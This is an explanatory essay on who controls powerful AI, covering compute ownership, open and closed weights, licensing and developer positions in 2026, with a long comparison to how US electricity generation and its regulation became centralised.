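# Centralised and decentralised control of powerful AI, and what the history of electricity generation teaches about the choice

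## What does it mean to centralise or decentralise control of AI?

The debate over centralised and decentralised control of AI is about who decides how the most capable AI systems are built, who may use them, and for what. Control is centralised when one or a few organisations make these decisions, and decentralised when many independent organisations or people can make them and none can overrule the rest. Most real arrangements fall between the two, and an industry can move in either direction. Electricity generation, for example, began in thousands of small plants, became concentrated in regulated monopolies, and later partly spread out again. People on both sides of the AI debate cite this history.

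### Basic terms

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers train a model by running it on vast amounts of data and adjusting the weights as they go. The first and largest stage of training, pre-training, gives the model its general abilities. Later stages, such as fine-tuning on selected examples, shape how it behaves. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's life into two phases. The development phase covers design, training and later enhancements, and in the deployment phase many copies of the model run at once on practical tasks. Both phases need compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run models.

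Anyone with a model's weights and enough compute can run it, so developers have to choose whether to release the weights. If a developer offers access through an application programming interface (API), it keeps the weights on servers it owns or rents, and customers send requests and receive answers. The developer can refuse customers, filter answers or withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot take the copies back. A government that wanted to slow AI down could act on data centres and on models behind an API, but it could not control files already stored on thousands of machines (Il Foglio, *Zuckerberg vs Amodei*, 2026).

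Even if a developer keeps its model's weights closed and perfectly secure, it can still lose some of their value, because others can train a model on the answers it sells. This is called distillation, and it transfers part of the original model's ability at lower cost.

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest capability reached so far. That level rises as models improve, but legislators have set fixed thresholds for training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the thresholds as 10^25 FLOP in European Union law and ten times as many, 10^26, in California and New York. These thresholds become outdated quickly, because once developers routinely train with more computation than the law specifies, a model can exceed the threshold and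 still be well behind the best.

### The layers at which someone can hold control

The lowest layer is physical and consists of chips and the data centres that house them. Sastry and colleagues argue that this layer is unusually easy to govern because large clusters of chips are hard to hide, their owners can stop others from using them, and their capacity is simple to count. A few companies also dominate the main steps of production, including chip design, fabrication and the supply of lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Data, algorithms and trained models have none of these properties, since people can copy them easily and one person's use takes nothing from another's.

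Training is the layer above the chips, where someone decides what model to build, how large to make it and which tests to run along the way. The next three layers are, in order, possession of the weights, the service that runs the model for users, and the decision about who may use it, at what price and with which safeguards switched on. The last layer is outside oversight, which is the power of a government, court or auditor to inspect or overrule any of the others.

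Anthropic's releases of November 2026 show that control can be centralised at some of these layers and decentralised at others. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model at the same price. Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it only to organisations that pass a verification programme and to some business customers through a security product. Customers can buy Fable from Anthropic directly or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Four companies therefore sell Fable, but Anthropic alone trained the model and decides who gets which version. Government can also limit Anthropic's control. In June 2026, Il Foglio reports, the White House restricted access to Anthropic's most advanced technology because officials feared that its ability to find software vulnerabilities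 could destabilise the financial system.

The reverse is also possible. Suppose an open-weight model's software runs only on chips from Nvidia, the largest maker of AI processors. Control of the weights is about as decentralised as it can be, because anyone may keep a copy and change it. But running a copy takes hardware, and Nvidia decides how many chips to sell, to whom and at what price, within the limits of US export controls. Engineers can often adapt a model to other chips, but the choice of suppliers is still narrow. Nvidia's chips account for more than 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply most of the rest, according to Mreža's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*. Users without chips can run open-weight models through the big cloud companies, but they are then sending requests to somebody else's server, as they would with a closed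 model.

### Where the machines stand, who owns them and who decides

Where compute is located, who owns it, and who chooses what to run on it are three separate facts, though people often treat them as one. A data centre's location determines which country's courts and police can reach the building. Ownership determines who collects the rent and who can sell the machines, but neither location nor ownership determines who chooses what to run on them.

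In *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates who owns chips rather than where they are located, since American companies commonly build data centres abroad and Chinese companies can rent compute offshore. The China category covers chips sold to companies based there, and Epoch AI warns against reading it as a measure of what the Chinese government owns. Ownership can be hard to determine because outside investors or a data-centre builder may hold part of a site through a joint venture, as will happen with Hyperion, a large data centre that Meta is building.

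OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading frontier developers, own very little of the hardware they depend on. They rent it from cloud companies, and sometimes from a competitor. SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026 and trains its own models, now rents out part of its data-centre capacity, and Parekh (2026), in *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI*, describes Anthropic as its biggest customer. Anthropic decides what to train on those machines while its contract lasts, but SpaceX decides whether to offer another contract.

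A developer whose models sell well may still not control the machines that run them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that when another company serves the models on its own compute, the developer may be unable to switch that compute to research. A stock market listing can spread ownership of an AI company among many people, but a small shareholder gains no say over which models the company trains or who may use them. SpaceX sold stock to the public in June 2026 and Anthropic filed to do the same that autumn, according to myMotherLode's *AI companies are barreling toward huge Wall Street debuts*.

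### One developer or one regulator

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) use "centralising" in a much narrower sense, to mean merging all the existing Western artificial general intelligence (AGI) projects or shutting down all but the leader. AGI here means AI that can match or surpass people across most kinds of intellectual work. By "western" they mostly mean American, because they assume that only the United States and China have plausible AGI developers. In the discussion beneath the post, they said more simply that control is centralised if "there's just one project doing pre-training".

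Licensing and safety rules, even strict ones, do not meet that test. Suppose five companies train frontier models and a regulator must approve each new training run. The regulator can refuse, but only the companies possess the models, sell their services and collect the profits. Each company also has the expertise to notice misconduct at the others and a commercial reason to offer customers an alternative. Hadshar and Davidson chose their definition because they worry mainly about one organisation having sole control of a very powerful technology, and licensing leaves that control divided. For the same reason, they do not count government involvement as centralisation, since a state can work with several developers through defence contracts or public-private partnerships.

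A commenter on the post objected that any regulation strong enough to work would amount to centralisation, because a central body would decide who may train which models, when and by what methods. The objection has some force, since a regulator that can veto training holds part of the control over how the most capable AI is built. That makes the arrangement partly centralised under the broader definition at the start of this section. The other side of the exchange was looking at different layers of the same arrangement, namely the weights, the service and most decisions about access. These stay with several companies, and a single project would draw most of its power over everyone else from them.

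Centralising the development of AI is also different from centralising its governance. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) considers only governance, and defines "centralisation" as the degree to which the coordination, oversight or regulation of AI issues sits under a single global institution. It treats centralisation as a spectrum. Trade is near one end, since most of it comes under the World Trade Organization, and environmental policy is much nearer the other, with hundreds of separate agreements that sometimes overlap. Centralisation in this sense doesn't depend on how many companies build AI, since either a single global regulator or many national ones could oversee any number of developers.

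Hadshar and Davidson mention two mixed designs that show the two questions are independent. In one, several projects continue, but each needs a central body's approval before it trains a significantly more capable model. This centralises part of governance and leaves development spread out. In the other, training is centralised in a single project, which does all the pre-training and safety testing and may do nothing else. The service is decentralised, because the project has to share its models with private companies that adapt them and compete to sell access.

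### Who holds what in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) provides the most direct figures on frontier developers, estimating how much compute five of them used in December 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The table's last column draws on Epoch AI's separate work on ownership.

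| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents, median) | 90% interval | Main owners of that compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google, its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta, its parent company |
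| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX, its parent company |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that the order of the top two is uncertain. Spending has also risen steeply since the date of the estimates. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

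Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI finds that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. Much of it serves other cloud customers or runs the systems that choose posts and advertisements on Google's and Meta's products. Epoch AI adds that the leading developers may take a much larger share within a few years.

Ownership is more concentrated than use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five largest "hyperscalers" (companies that run data centres on a vast scale), owned 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI could count at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The count is incomplete and omits chips smuggled into China past export controls, so it may understate China's share. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone holds around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022,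 and chips of its own design make up about three quarters of that. Google is present at nearly every layer. It designs chips, owns data centres, trains frontier models, sells access to them, and rents machines to Anthropic, a direct rival.

TecAdmin lists eight models that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba released in ten days of November 2026. All eight have closed weights and are available only through an API. Alibaba's presence on the list shows that Epoch AI's table, which covers five leading developers, is not a full count. Moonshot, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Il Foglio ranks it level with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, although open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on the measure in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A reasonable count of frontier developers is therefore between five and seven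 or eight, depending on how far behind the leader a company can be and still count.

### The main positions

One camp wants powerful AI to be developed by a single project, or by a few developers under tight control. Forethought, the research organisation that published Hadshar and Davidson's analysis, gives the example of a "Manhattan Project for AI", named after the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Anthropic's practice is close to the milder version, in which a few developers are tightly controlled. It keeps its model weights closed and screens the users of its least restricted model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies that open weights necessarily help defenders more than attackers.

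Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, favour distributing AI broadly, and both opposed limits on downloadable models in the July 2026 dispute over open weights. Huang argues that a country must be able to run models on its own hardware to have technological sovereignty, though he wants closed models to exist as well. Zuckerberg warns against concentrating AI in a few hands, but Meta has released a closed model, Muse Spark, citing security as the reason.

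Others favour private supply under public rules, in which several companies compete and a government sets the conditions. Hadshar and Davidson lean this way. Their best guess, which they call very uncertain, is that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Companies do not always fit into one camp. OpenAI signed both the July letter defending open weights and a petition asking the US government to back an international effort to develop ways to slow AI development.

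## Why did electricity generation move into large central power stations?

The electricity industry began with two rival kinds of supply. A central station sold electricity to many customers over shared wires. An isolated plant stood inside the factory, hotel or office block that used its output, and the building's owner usually owned the generator too.

Thomas Edison sold both central stations and isolated plants, which each served a single customer. His Pearl Street Station in New York opened on 4 September 1882 and was the first commercial central power station in the United States, according to the Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. It started with 59 customers and burned about 10 pounds of coal for every kilowatt-hour it produced. Isolated plants were often easier to sell, because one customer could buy without waiting for neighbours to sign up. Seven years after Pearl Street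 opened, electric utilities still owned less than half of the country's generating capacity, according to Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982).

### How long users went on making their own power

Devine's figures draw on census data and cover 1889 to 1954. The last column below shows the share of capacity owned by organisations outside the utility industry, most of which generated electricity for their own use.

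| Year | Utilities (MW) | Factories (MW) | Railways, mines, farms and services (MW) | Share outside utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 89 | 10 | 102 | 56% |
| 1899 | 895 | 190 | 835 | 53% |
| 1902 | 1,211 | 482 | 1,292 | 59% |
| 1907 | 2,708 | 1,350 | 2,748 | 60% |
| 1912 | 5,163 | 2,485 | 3,327 | 53% |
| 1917 | 8,990 | 3,705 | 2,792 | 42% |
| 1920 | 12,709 | 4,538 | 2,184 | 35% |
| 1925 | 21,463 | 6,218 | 2,394 | 29% |
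| 1929 | 29,828 | 7,467 | 1,398 | 23% |
| 1939 | 38,847 | 10,339 | 244 | 21% |

Capacity can mislead, because an idle generator counts as much as one that runs all day. For the early years, however, the shares of electricity generated are very close to the capacity shares. *Electric Light and Power* (Gould 1946) gives the electricity that utilities generated, and the Census Bureau's *Use of Electric Energy* gives the national total. Subtracting the first from the second leaves 58% of generation outside the utilities in 1902, 59% in 1907, 54% in 1912 and 42% in 1917. The 1902 figure is the least reliable, because many stations had few meters and estimated their output.

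Factories kept generating much of their own electricity for longer than these totals suggest. In 1904, motors running on the factory's own electricity made up 72% of electric motor capacity in manufacturing. The share fell to 64% in 1909, 56% in 1914, 43% in 1919, 40% in 1925 and 36% in 1929, and was still 36% in 1939. The Census Bureau's *Power Equipment and Energy Consumption* (1942) reports a similar split for 1939, measured in energy. Manufacturers bought 45.0 billion kilowatt-hours and generated 28.8 billion, or 39% of the total, though they sold about a tenth of what they generated.

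Manufacturers kept generating their own electricity as these shares fell. Their generating capacity grew almost eightfold between 1907 and 1939, but the utilities' capacity grew about fourteenfold because they won most of the new demand. Devine explains that few manufacturers were willing to write off equipment that still worked, whereas the owner of a new factory could design it around purchased power. Many small firms had never owned a generator. They had rented floor space in large buildings along with a share of the power from a rotating shaft, and the utilities were the first to offer them electricity. The capacity owned by railways, mines and other users outside manufacturing did shrink, from 3,327 megawatts in 1912 to 244 in 1939.

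### Alternating current and distance

Edison's early stations produced direct current, which flows one way, at roughly the voltage a lamp needed. This low voltage kept each station close to its customers. The power a wire carries is the voltage times the current, but the power it wastes as heat is the square of the current times the wire's resistance. Suppose a station sends 100 kilowatts down a line with a resistance of 0.01 ohms. At 100 volts, the current is 1,000 amperes and the line wastes 10 kilowatts, a tenth of the power. At 1,000 volts, the current is 100 amperes and the line wastes 0.1 kilowatts. Engineers could also reduce the waste with thicker wires, but copper was expensive and the cost rose with every extra street.

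Electricity is best transmitted at high voltage and used in lamps at low voltage, but in the 1880s engineers had no cheap way to convert direct current between the two. Alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, solved this problem. When it flows through one coil of a transformer, it induces a voltage in a second coil, and the ratio of turns in the two coils sets the ratio of the voltages. A station could raise the voltage for transmission, and a transformer near the customer could lower it again. George Westinghouse began selling alternating current for lighting in 1886, and ten years later his generators at Niagara Falls were supplying Buffalo, more than 20 miles away.

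Motors were slower to switch to alternating current. Nikola Tesla developed an alternating-current motor in 1888, and Westinghouse began selling one in 1892. It was lighter and cheaper than a direct-current motor and did not spark, but its speed was hard to vary, and direct-current motors drove nearly all electrically powered factory machinery until after 1900. Once utilities could supply lamps and motors from the same system, one station could serve a much larger and more varied market.

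Long transmission lines made large stations possible, but building one made sense only if it could produce electricity more cheaply than several small ones. According to Devine, economies of scale in generation were not significant until the steam turbine arrived.

### Steam turbines and size

In older steam engines, steam pushed a piston back and forth, and a crank used this motion to turn a wheel. In a turbine, steam drives blades fixed to a shaft, which spins much faster, so a smaller and cheaper generator can produce the same power. Turbines cost less per kilowatt than steam engines, and their unit cost fell faster as they got larger. They made up about a tenth of utilities' capacity in 1902 (119 megawatts), just over half in 1917 (4,693 megawatts) and about two thirds in 1927 (17,072 megawatts).

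The fuel savings were large. In Devine's representative figures for 1900 to 1920, a factory with its own boiler, steam engine and generator turned about 7 to 9% of the energy in its coal into electricity. Detroit Edison, a utility somewhat more efficient than the national average, converted 16% in 1922 and delivered about 14% to customers after losing a tenth of the electricity in transmission. It burned 1.7 pounds of coal per kilowatt-hour, roughly a sixth of what Pearl Street had used.

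Small users gained most from buying power. Even before turbines, a steam engine of 5 to 10 horsepower burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal for each horsepower-hour, while one of 500 to 1,000 horsepower could burn as little as 1.5. In an 1891 lecture that Devine quotes, the engineer Louis Bell calculated that a workshop could buy five horsepower of electric drive for the daily wage of the man who tended a small engine and its boiler.

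A large manufacturer had less reason to switch. Fuel or purchased electricity usually made up 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so even a big saving on power barely changed the price of the goods. Large factories could also install their own turbines, and by 1939 turbines supplied 69% of the power that drove generators in manufacturing plants. The utilities' advantage was that they could buy much bigger turbines than most factories could use, but a big turbine is profitable only if customers use enough electricity to keep it running.

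### Why pooled customers need less plant

A power station has to be large enough to meet peak demand, and its owner pays for that capacity even when it is idle. Load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand, measures how fully the plant is used.

In an invented example, an office and a tramway each have a peak demand of 100 kilowatts and an average of 40, but they peak at different hours and together never need more than 120 kilowatts. If each builds its own plant, they need 200 kilowatts of capacity to meet a combined average demand of 80, and each plant has a load factor of 40%. A shared station needs only 120 kilowatts of capacity to meet the same demand, so its load factor is 80 divided by 120, or 67%. It needs 40% less capacity for each unit of electricity sold.

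None of this saving depends on better machines. It comes entirely from the difference in timing, and it would disappear if the office and the tramway peaked together, because the shared station would then need 200 kilowatts as well. The owner must also set the cost of the wires against the saving. (A real station would keep some spare capacity in case a generator failed, but so would an isolated plant, and a small plant with one generator needs a second one to be safe.)

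Factory managers saw the same effect in their own workshops. If one motor drove a group of machines through belts and shafts, it only had to cover the group's usual combined load, since the machines rarely all ran at full power together. When manufacturers gave each machine its own motor, the motors' total capacity was often five to seven times that of the shared motor.

The early central stations had a poor load factor because they sold electricity for lighting, and many ran only in the evening. Gould uses the utilities' revenue to trace their search for daytime customers. Lighting provided 85% of revenue in 1902, 77% in 1907 and 61% in 1917, while the share from stationary motors rose from 12% to 34% between 1902 and 1917. Over the same period, output increased tenfold and average revenue per kilowatt-hour fell from 3.36 cents to 1.97 cents. Falling costs explain only part of that drop,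 because utilities were also selling a growing share of their electricity to industrial customers at low rates.

### Insull's prices in Chicago

Samuel Insull, formerly Edison's private secretary, took over Chicago Edison, then a small company, in the early 1890s. The customers he most wanted were the department stores, hotels and office buildings in the city centre, which generated their own electricity on site, and the tramway companies, which had their own powerhouses. Their demand would improve his load factor, but none of them would close a working plant to pay the household price for light.

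His solution was to stop charging everyone the same price per unit. In the later 1890s Chicago Edison adopted a system devised by Arthur Wright, an engineer in Brighton, England. A meter recorded each customer's highest demand during the billing period. The customer paid a high rate for a first block of electricity, whose size depended on that peak, and a much lower rate for the rest. Later tariffs simplified this into two charges, one for each kilowatt of peak demand and one for each kilowatt-hour used.

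Suppose the charges are $2 a month per kilowatt of peak demand and 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. The office in the earlier example, with its peak of 100 kilowatts and average of 40, uses 28,800 kilowatt-hours in a 30-day month. It pays $200 for its peak and $288 for its electricity, or about 1.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. A theatre with the same peak but an average of only 10 kilowatts pays $200 plus $72, or about 3.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The office pays less than half as much per kilowatt-hour under the same published tariff because its demand is steadier.

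Insull also charged very low rates at slack hours. The plant was already there, so electricity at those hours cost him little more than the fuel, and he could still make a profit. He used these cheap contracts to persuade tramway companies to buy from him. Gould describes the same practice across the industry, with large industrial users paying low rates for electricity at hours when households needed little.

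The charge for peak demand has puzzled economists because it is based on the customer's own peak, even if the station is busiest at another time. Suppose the station serving the office and the tramway reaches its peak of 120 kilowatts at six in the evening. At ten in the morning, the office takes 100 kilowatts and the tramway 10. If the office takes another 10 kilowatts at ten, the station needs no new capacity, but the office's bill rises by $20 a month. A tariff meant only to recover the cost of capacity would charge for use at six o'clock.

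Neufeld (1987), in *Price Discrimination and the Adoption of the Electricity Demand Charge*, argues that utilities used the demand charge for profit-maximising price discrimination, meaning that they set prices by what each customer would otherwise have to pay as well as by the cost of serving them. The charge became widespread between 1905 and 1915, when industry still got most of its electricity from isolated plants. An isolated plant has to meet its owner's peak demand, whatever the hour, so its cost per unit is lowest for an owner with steady demand. The demand charge followed the same pattern, so utilities gave their lowest prices to the customers who could most cheaply generate for themselves and charged other customers more.

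If he is right, the price that persuaded the owner of a large isolated plant to buy from a utility is poor evidence of what it cost to serve that customer. In 1937 large commercial and industrial users paid an average of 1.14 cents per kilowatt-hour, while households paid 4.32 cents. Gould points out that part of the difference reflects real costs, since utilities deliver industrial power at higher voltage and in bulk, and he leaves open whether the rest was unfair to households. Households may still have gained, because a factory that paid more than the extra cost of supplying it helped pay for the utility's plant, which would otherwise have stood idle for much of the day.

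### Was the outcome inevitable?

The best-known history of these systems, Thomas Hughes's *Networks of Power* (1983), attributes much of their growth to economics. Managers with expensive plant looked for customers who would use it when it was otherwise idle, extended their territory to find them, and then built larger and cheaper units to serve the bigger load. Each step made the next more attractive. Politics also mattered in his account. Engineers in London had access to the same machines as those in Chicago and Berlin, but many small stations survived there well into the twentieth century, largely because local authorities guarded their powers over supply.

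*Would Thomas Edison Recognize Today's Grid?* adds an economic reason for one company to own both the stations and the wires. A power station is worth little without a line to its customers, and neither can easily be moved. If separate companies owned them, the owner of the line could wait until the station was built and then demand a larger share of the revenue, which economists call the hold-up problem. Supply and demand on a network must also match at every moment, which was hard to arrange by contract when companies had no quick way to measure and control what others were doing. A single company could avoid both problems by giving instructions to its own staff.

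Sociologists have challenged the view that efficiency alone explains the move to central stations. Granovetter and MacGuire (1998), in *The making of an industry*, argue that personal networks, access to finance and industry associations helped central stations prevail over other workable forms. On this account, Edison's former associates, including Insull, knew and trusted one another, had links to investors, and used their positions in the trade associations to promote their own kind of company. Chung (1997), in *Networks and Governance in Trade Associations*, develops the argument for two of these associations between 1885 and 1910 and describes two alternatives. In one, each building or neighbourhood would have had its own generator. In the other, some companies would have generated and transmitted electricity and sold it to locally owned distributors.

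Insull had to campaign for his model. The think tank FAI, in *Samuel Insull* (2025), recounts how he told the National Electric Light Association, the main trade group, that utilities should accept state price regulation in return for exclusive territories. His colleagues at first scoffed. He argued partly that investors would lend more cheaply to a monopoly than to one of several competitors. Borrowing costs matter a great deal in a business that must build before it can sell, so a company with cheaper finance could undercut an equally efficient rival.

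The capacity figures give some support to the economic account. By 1902 alternating current had been on sale for more than fifteen years and many utilities had adopted Wright's pricing, but the utilities' share of national capacity was no higher in 1907 than in 1902. It rose rapidly only after that, from 40% in 1907 to 65% in 1920, while turbines were replacing steam engines in central stations. That fits the explanation that large stations became more economical once turbines were available. But state regulation and demand charges spread in the same years, and a single national series cannot separate their effects from the turbine's.

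The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they partly explain different things. Pooling and turbines are good reasons for customers to share large stations over a common network, and lobbying could not have given an isolated 100-kilowatt plant the fuel economy of a large turbine. They are much weaker reasons for one company to own everything. In the example of the office and the tramway, 120 kilowatts would be enough even if several companies owned parts of that capacity and shared the wires. The hold-up problem favours a single owner, but the second of Chung's alternatives would have kept the large stations and given the local wires to someone else. Public ownership was another possibility, and Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026) describes a long contest between private companies and a political movement for municipal supply. So the move towards large stations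 was probably very hard to avoid in dense cities, while the private, integrated monopolies that came to own most of them depended far more on politics and organisation.

### Factories that also used the heat

Even with larger turbines and clever pricing, utilities could not win over some factories, which kept their own plants because they could use the heat left over from generating power. A steam engine that converts a tenth of its coal's energy into power leaves most of the rest as heat, much of it in the exhaust steam. A central station usually threw this heat away, because steam cools in long pipes and few customers lived close enough to use it. A paper mill could use it to dry paper, and a large building could use it to heat rooms. Since the mill had to raise steam anyway, it could pass the steam through an engine or turbine first and get electricity for only a little extra coal. Buying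 electricity saved the mill money only if the utility's price was lower than the cost of that extra coal and the generating equipment, and even a utility with twice the mill's electrical efficiency might be unable to offer such a price.

In 1939, much of the remaining on-site power was in industries that use a great deal of heat. According to that year's census, iron and steel, paper, chemicals, and petroleum and coal products owned 55% of the engine, turbine and water-wheel capacity in American factories. Some of these industries also had waste fuel to burn, such as gas from blast furnaces. Printing and publishing, which needs little heat or fuel, owned about 0.3%. Heat is not the only possible explanation for the difference. The figures include machines that drove equipment directly as well as those that drove generators, and printers had taken up electric motors unusually early.

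## How were the electricity monopolies regulated, and where did regulation fail?

In the United States, electricity regulation began with physical safety, and most states did not control prices until about twenty years later. During the 1880s, New York let several lighting companies compete in the same streets, and each put up its own poles. Hanging a wire cost much less than burying an insulated one, as Edison had done downtown, according to a City University of New York history of the city's 1888 blizzard. Telegraph, telephone, fire-alarm and stock-ticker wires ran above the same streets, and a wire that normally carried a weak signal could kill if it touched a lighting wire at 2,000 volts.

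### Deaths from overhead wires

In *The 'Old AI'*, Clarke and Cooke (2022) look to this period for lessons about governing AI and argue that accidents spurred regulation. They cite the 1888 blizzard that tore down power lines, the death of a lineman above a lunchtime crowd in Manhattan, and a fire that destroyed Pearl Street Station in 1890. In their account, these events led governments to require companies to bury high-voltage lines. They also credit the accidents with leading the manufacturer Thomson-Houston to develop lightning arresters and switches that shut a system down during a surge. The company refused to put alternating current into homes until it had a safer transformer.

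Neither author is a historian, they spent about two weeks on the research, and Clarke thought the post more likely than not contained an important error. The post is right that the public was frightened, but its order of events is less reliable. *Fearing electricity* (Sullivan, 1995) documents that fear, describing Americans who wanted electric light while fearing its physical hazards.

New York had ordered companies to bury their wires well before the worst known deaths. The city and the companies had been fighting over burial since 1884, and in March 1888 the *New York Tribune* reminded readers that a law already required it. The NYC Municipal Archives' *The Electric Grid* also dates rules on poles and underground cables to 1887 or earlier. The companies avoided complying. Whenever the city passed an ordinance, businessmen such as Jay Gould, the head of Western Union, won an injunction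 against it, and Brush Electric threatened to leave the city.

Two deaths in October 1889 ended the companies' ability to delay the existing rule. On the 8th, a live wire killed a lineman, Charles Erdmann. Three days later, John Feeks of Western Union died on the wires at Chambers and Centre Streets, and his body hung for more than an hour in front of thousands of people. Mayor Hugh Grant asked the Board of Electrical Control to have all badly insulated wires removed at once. The board did not adopt his motion, and four days later he ordered the current to the city's arc lights, its main electric street lamps, switched off. According to CUNY, the courts then refused further injunctions, and over the next few years the companies took down the poles and buried thousands of wires.

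The claim about Thomson-Houston has a similar problem. Thomas Hughes briefly discusses the company in *Harold P. Brown and the Executioner's Current* (1958), where he reports that the inventor Elihu Thomson advised against alternating current on safety grounds until he found a protective device for the transformer. If the insulation between a transformer's two coils fails, the street voltage can reach the lamps and switches inside a house. The company began selling alternating-current equipment in 1887, so Thomson's caution came before all three accidents on Clarke and Cooke's list.

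Insurers dealt with indoor hazards earlier and with less resistance. The New York Board of Fire Underwriters issued installation rules in 1881, and insurers charged less for buildings that followed such rules and used approved products. Professional bodies agreed on a national electrical code in 1897, and Underwriters Laboratories, a testing organisation, published a list of approved devices the next year. This worked because insurers paid when buildings burned, and owners wanted cheaper cover. Fire insurers paid nothing when a wire killed a lineman, so they had little reason to press for burying the wires.

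### Edison's campaign against alternating current

Edison's company sold low-voltage direct current and was losing business to Westinghouse. By 1887 it was warning the public about Westinghouse's alternating current system. The Henry Ford's *A Warning from the Edison Electric Light Company* describes a company publication from that year that reprinted reports of deaths from high-voltage alternating current and accused the system's backers of misleading investors.

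Harold Brown, an electrical engineer, joined the attack in 1888. Hughes documents his links with Edison's side, though Brown presented himself as trying to save lives. Brown experimented on animals at Edison's laboratory, and an officer of the Edison company asked him to send his pamphlets to legislators in Missouri. When New York adopted electrocution for capital crimes, Brown worked to have the state use Westinghouse's generators. He called alternating current the "executioner's current" in a circular letter. The *New York Sun* exposed the arrangement in August 1889 by printing 45 letters from his correspondence.

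Three days after Feeks died, Lloyd Bryce, the editor of the *North American Review*, telegraphed Edison to ask for an article on the danger, urging him to be quick because the public would soon forget the circumstances (Bryce to Edison, 1889). In *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, Edison (1889) wrote that he wished "to prohibit entirely the use of alternating currents" and proposed limiting direct current to 600 or 700 volts. He opposed burying the high-voltage wires because he believed that no known insulation would hold for long and that the current would escape into telephone lines and low-voltage circuits in the same conduits.

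Such a limit would have hurt Edison's competitors but not Edison, whose own network never exceeded 220 volts. He admitted that a lower voltage needed more copper. Forty arc lamps on one circuit took 2,000 volts, and dividing them among four circuits would cut this to 500 volts but require two and a half times as much copper. He also wanted each station to serve a smaller district, with new stations for the areas beyond it. A legislature that adopted his plan as a safety measure would therefore also have shaped the industry, by keeping generation in many small stations close to their customers and making the large stations of the next two decades very hard to build.

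Edison denied that he was arguing for a monopoly, and he probably believed much of what he wrote. Rutgers University, which publishes his papers, describes some of his motives as "plainly self-serving" and others as principled. High-voltage lines killed at least five people in New York in the last four months of 1889. Edison also thought that alternating current did more damage to the body than direct current, and modern medicine partly supports this view.

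Alternating current is inherently more dangerous than direct current, so Clarke and Cooke are wrong to write that neither is. In a shock lasting more than two seconds, about 50 milliamperes of alternating current can cause a fatal heart rhythm, compared with 150 of direct current, according to *Conduction of Electrical Current to and Through the Human Body* (Fish and Geddes, 2009). Alternating current also makes the muscles clench, so a person often cannot let go of the wire. Doctors consider it more dangerous because of this longer contact, according to *Assessment and Management of Electrical Injuries in Adults in the Emergency Department* (Smith, Kidd and colleagues, 2026).

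At the voltages that killed linemen, however, the difference hardly mattered. Fish and Geddes put the body's internal resistance at about 300 ohms and explain that the skin's protection breaks down at 500 volts or more. A 2,000-volt wire could therefore drive nearly 7 amperes (2,000 ÷ 300) through a person. Even if shoes and poor contact raised the resistance tenfold, the current would be about 0.7 amperes, still above the danger level for either kind of current.

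Edison's case against burying the wires was much weaker. Even Brown, in his letter to the *New York Post*, conceded that burial would greatly reduce the risk, though he thought some would remain. Self-interest does not explain this part of Edison's argument very well, since his own lines were already underground and a burial rule would have imposed costs mainly on his rivals.

The other side was no more reliable. The industry's National Electric Light Association passed a unanimous resolution that neither current was dangerous. Brown publicly blamed alternating current for thirty deaths, while investigators working for Westinghouse found only one that it might have caused. Both counts came from people with a stake in the answer. Competitors drew useful attention to a hazard that the owners of the wires wanted to ignore, but they were a poor guide to its size or the best remedy. New York needed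 an independent body that could test the claims and order repairs. Edison recommended something close to this, regular inspections modelled on the city's boiler inspections.

### Exclusive territory in return for price control

Safety rules did not limit prices. As local companies merged and customers had fewer alternatives, states began to regulate utilities as monopolies. New York and Wisconsin set up powerful commissions in 1907, and most other states followed over the next fifteen years or so. A utility received an exclusive territory and in return had to serve customers there on published terms, at prices the commission approved.

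The economic argument was that electricity supply is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more. A second set of wires in the same street costs nearly as much as the first and adds little if the first has spare capacity. Knowledge Problem's *Is Our 20th-Century Grid Up to the Current Task?* explains that the commissions predated economists' formal theory of natural monopoly.

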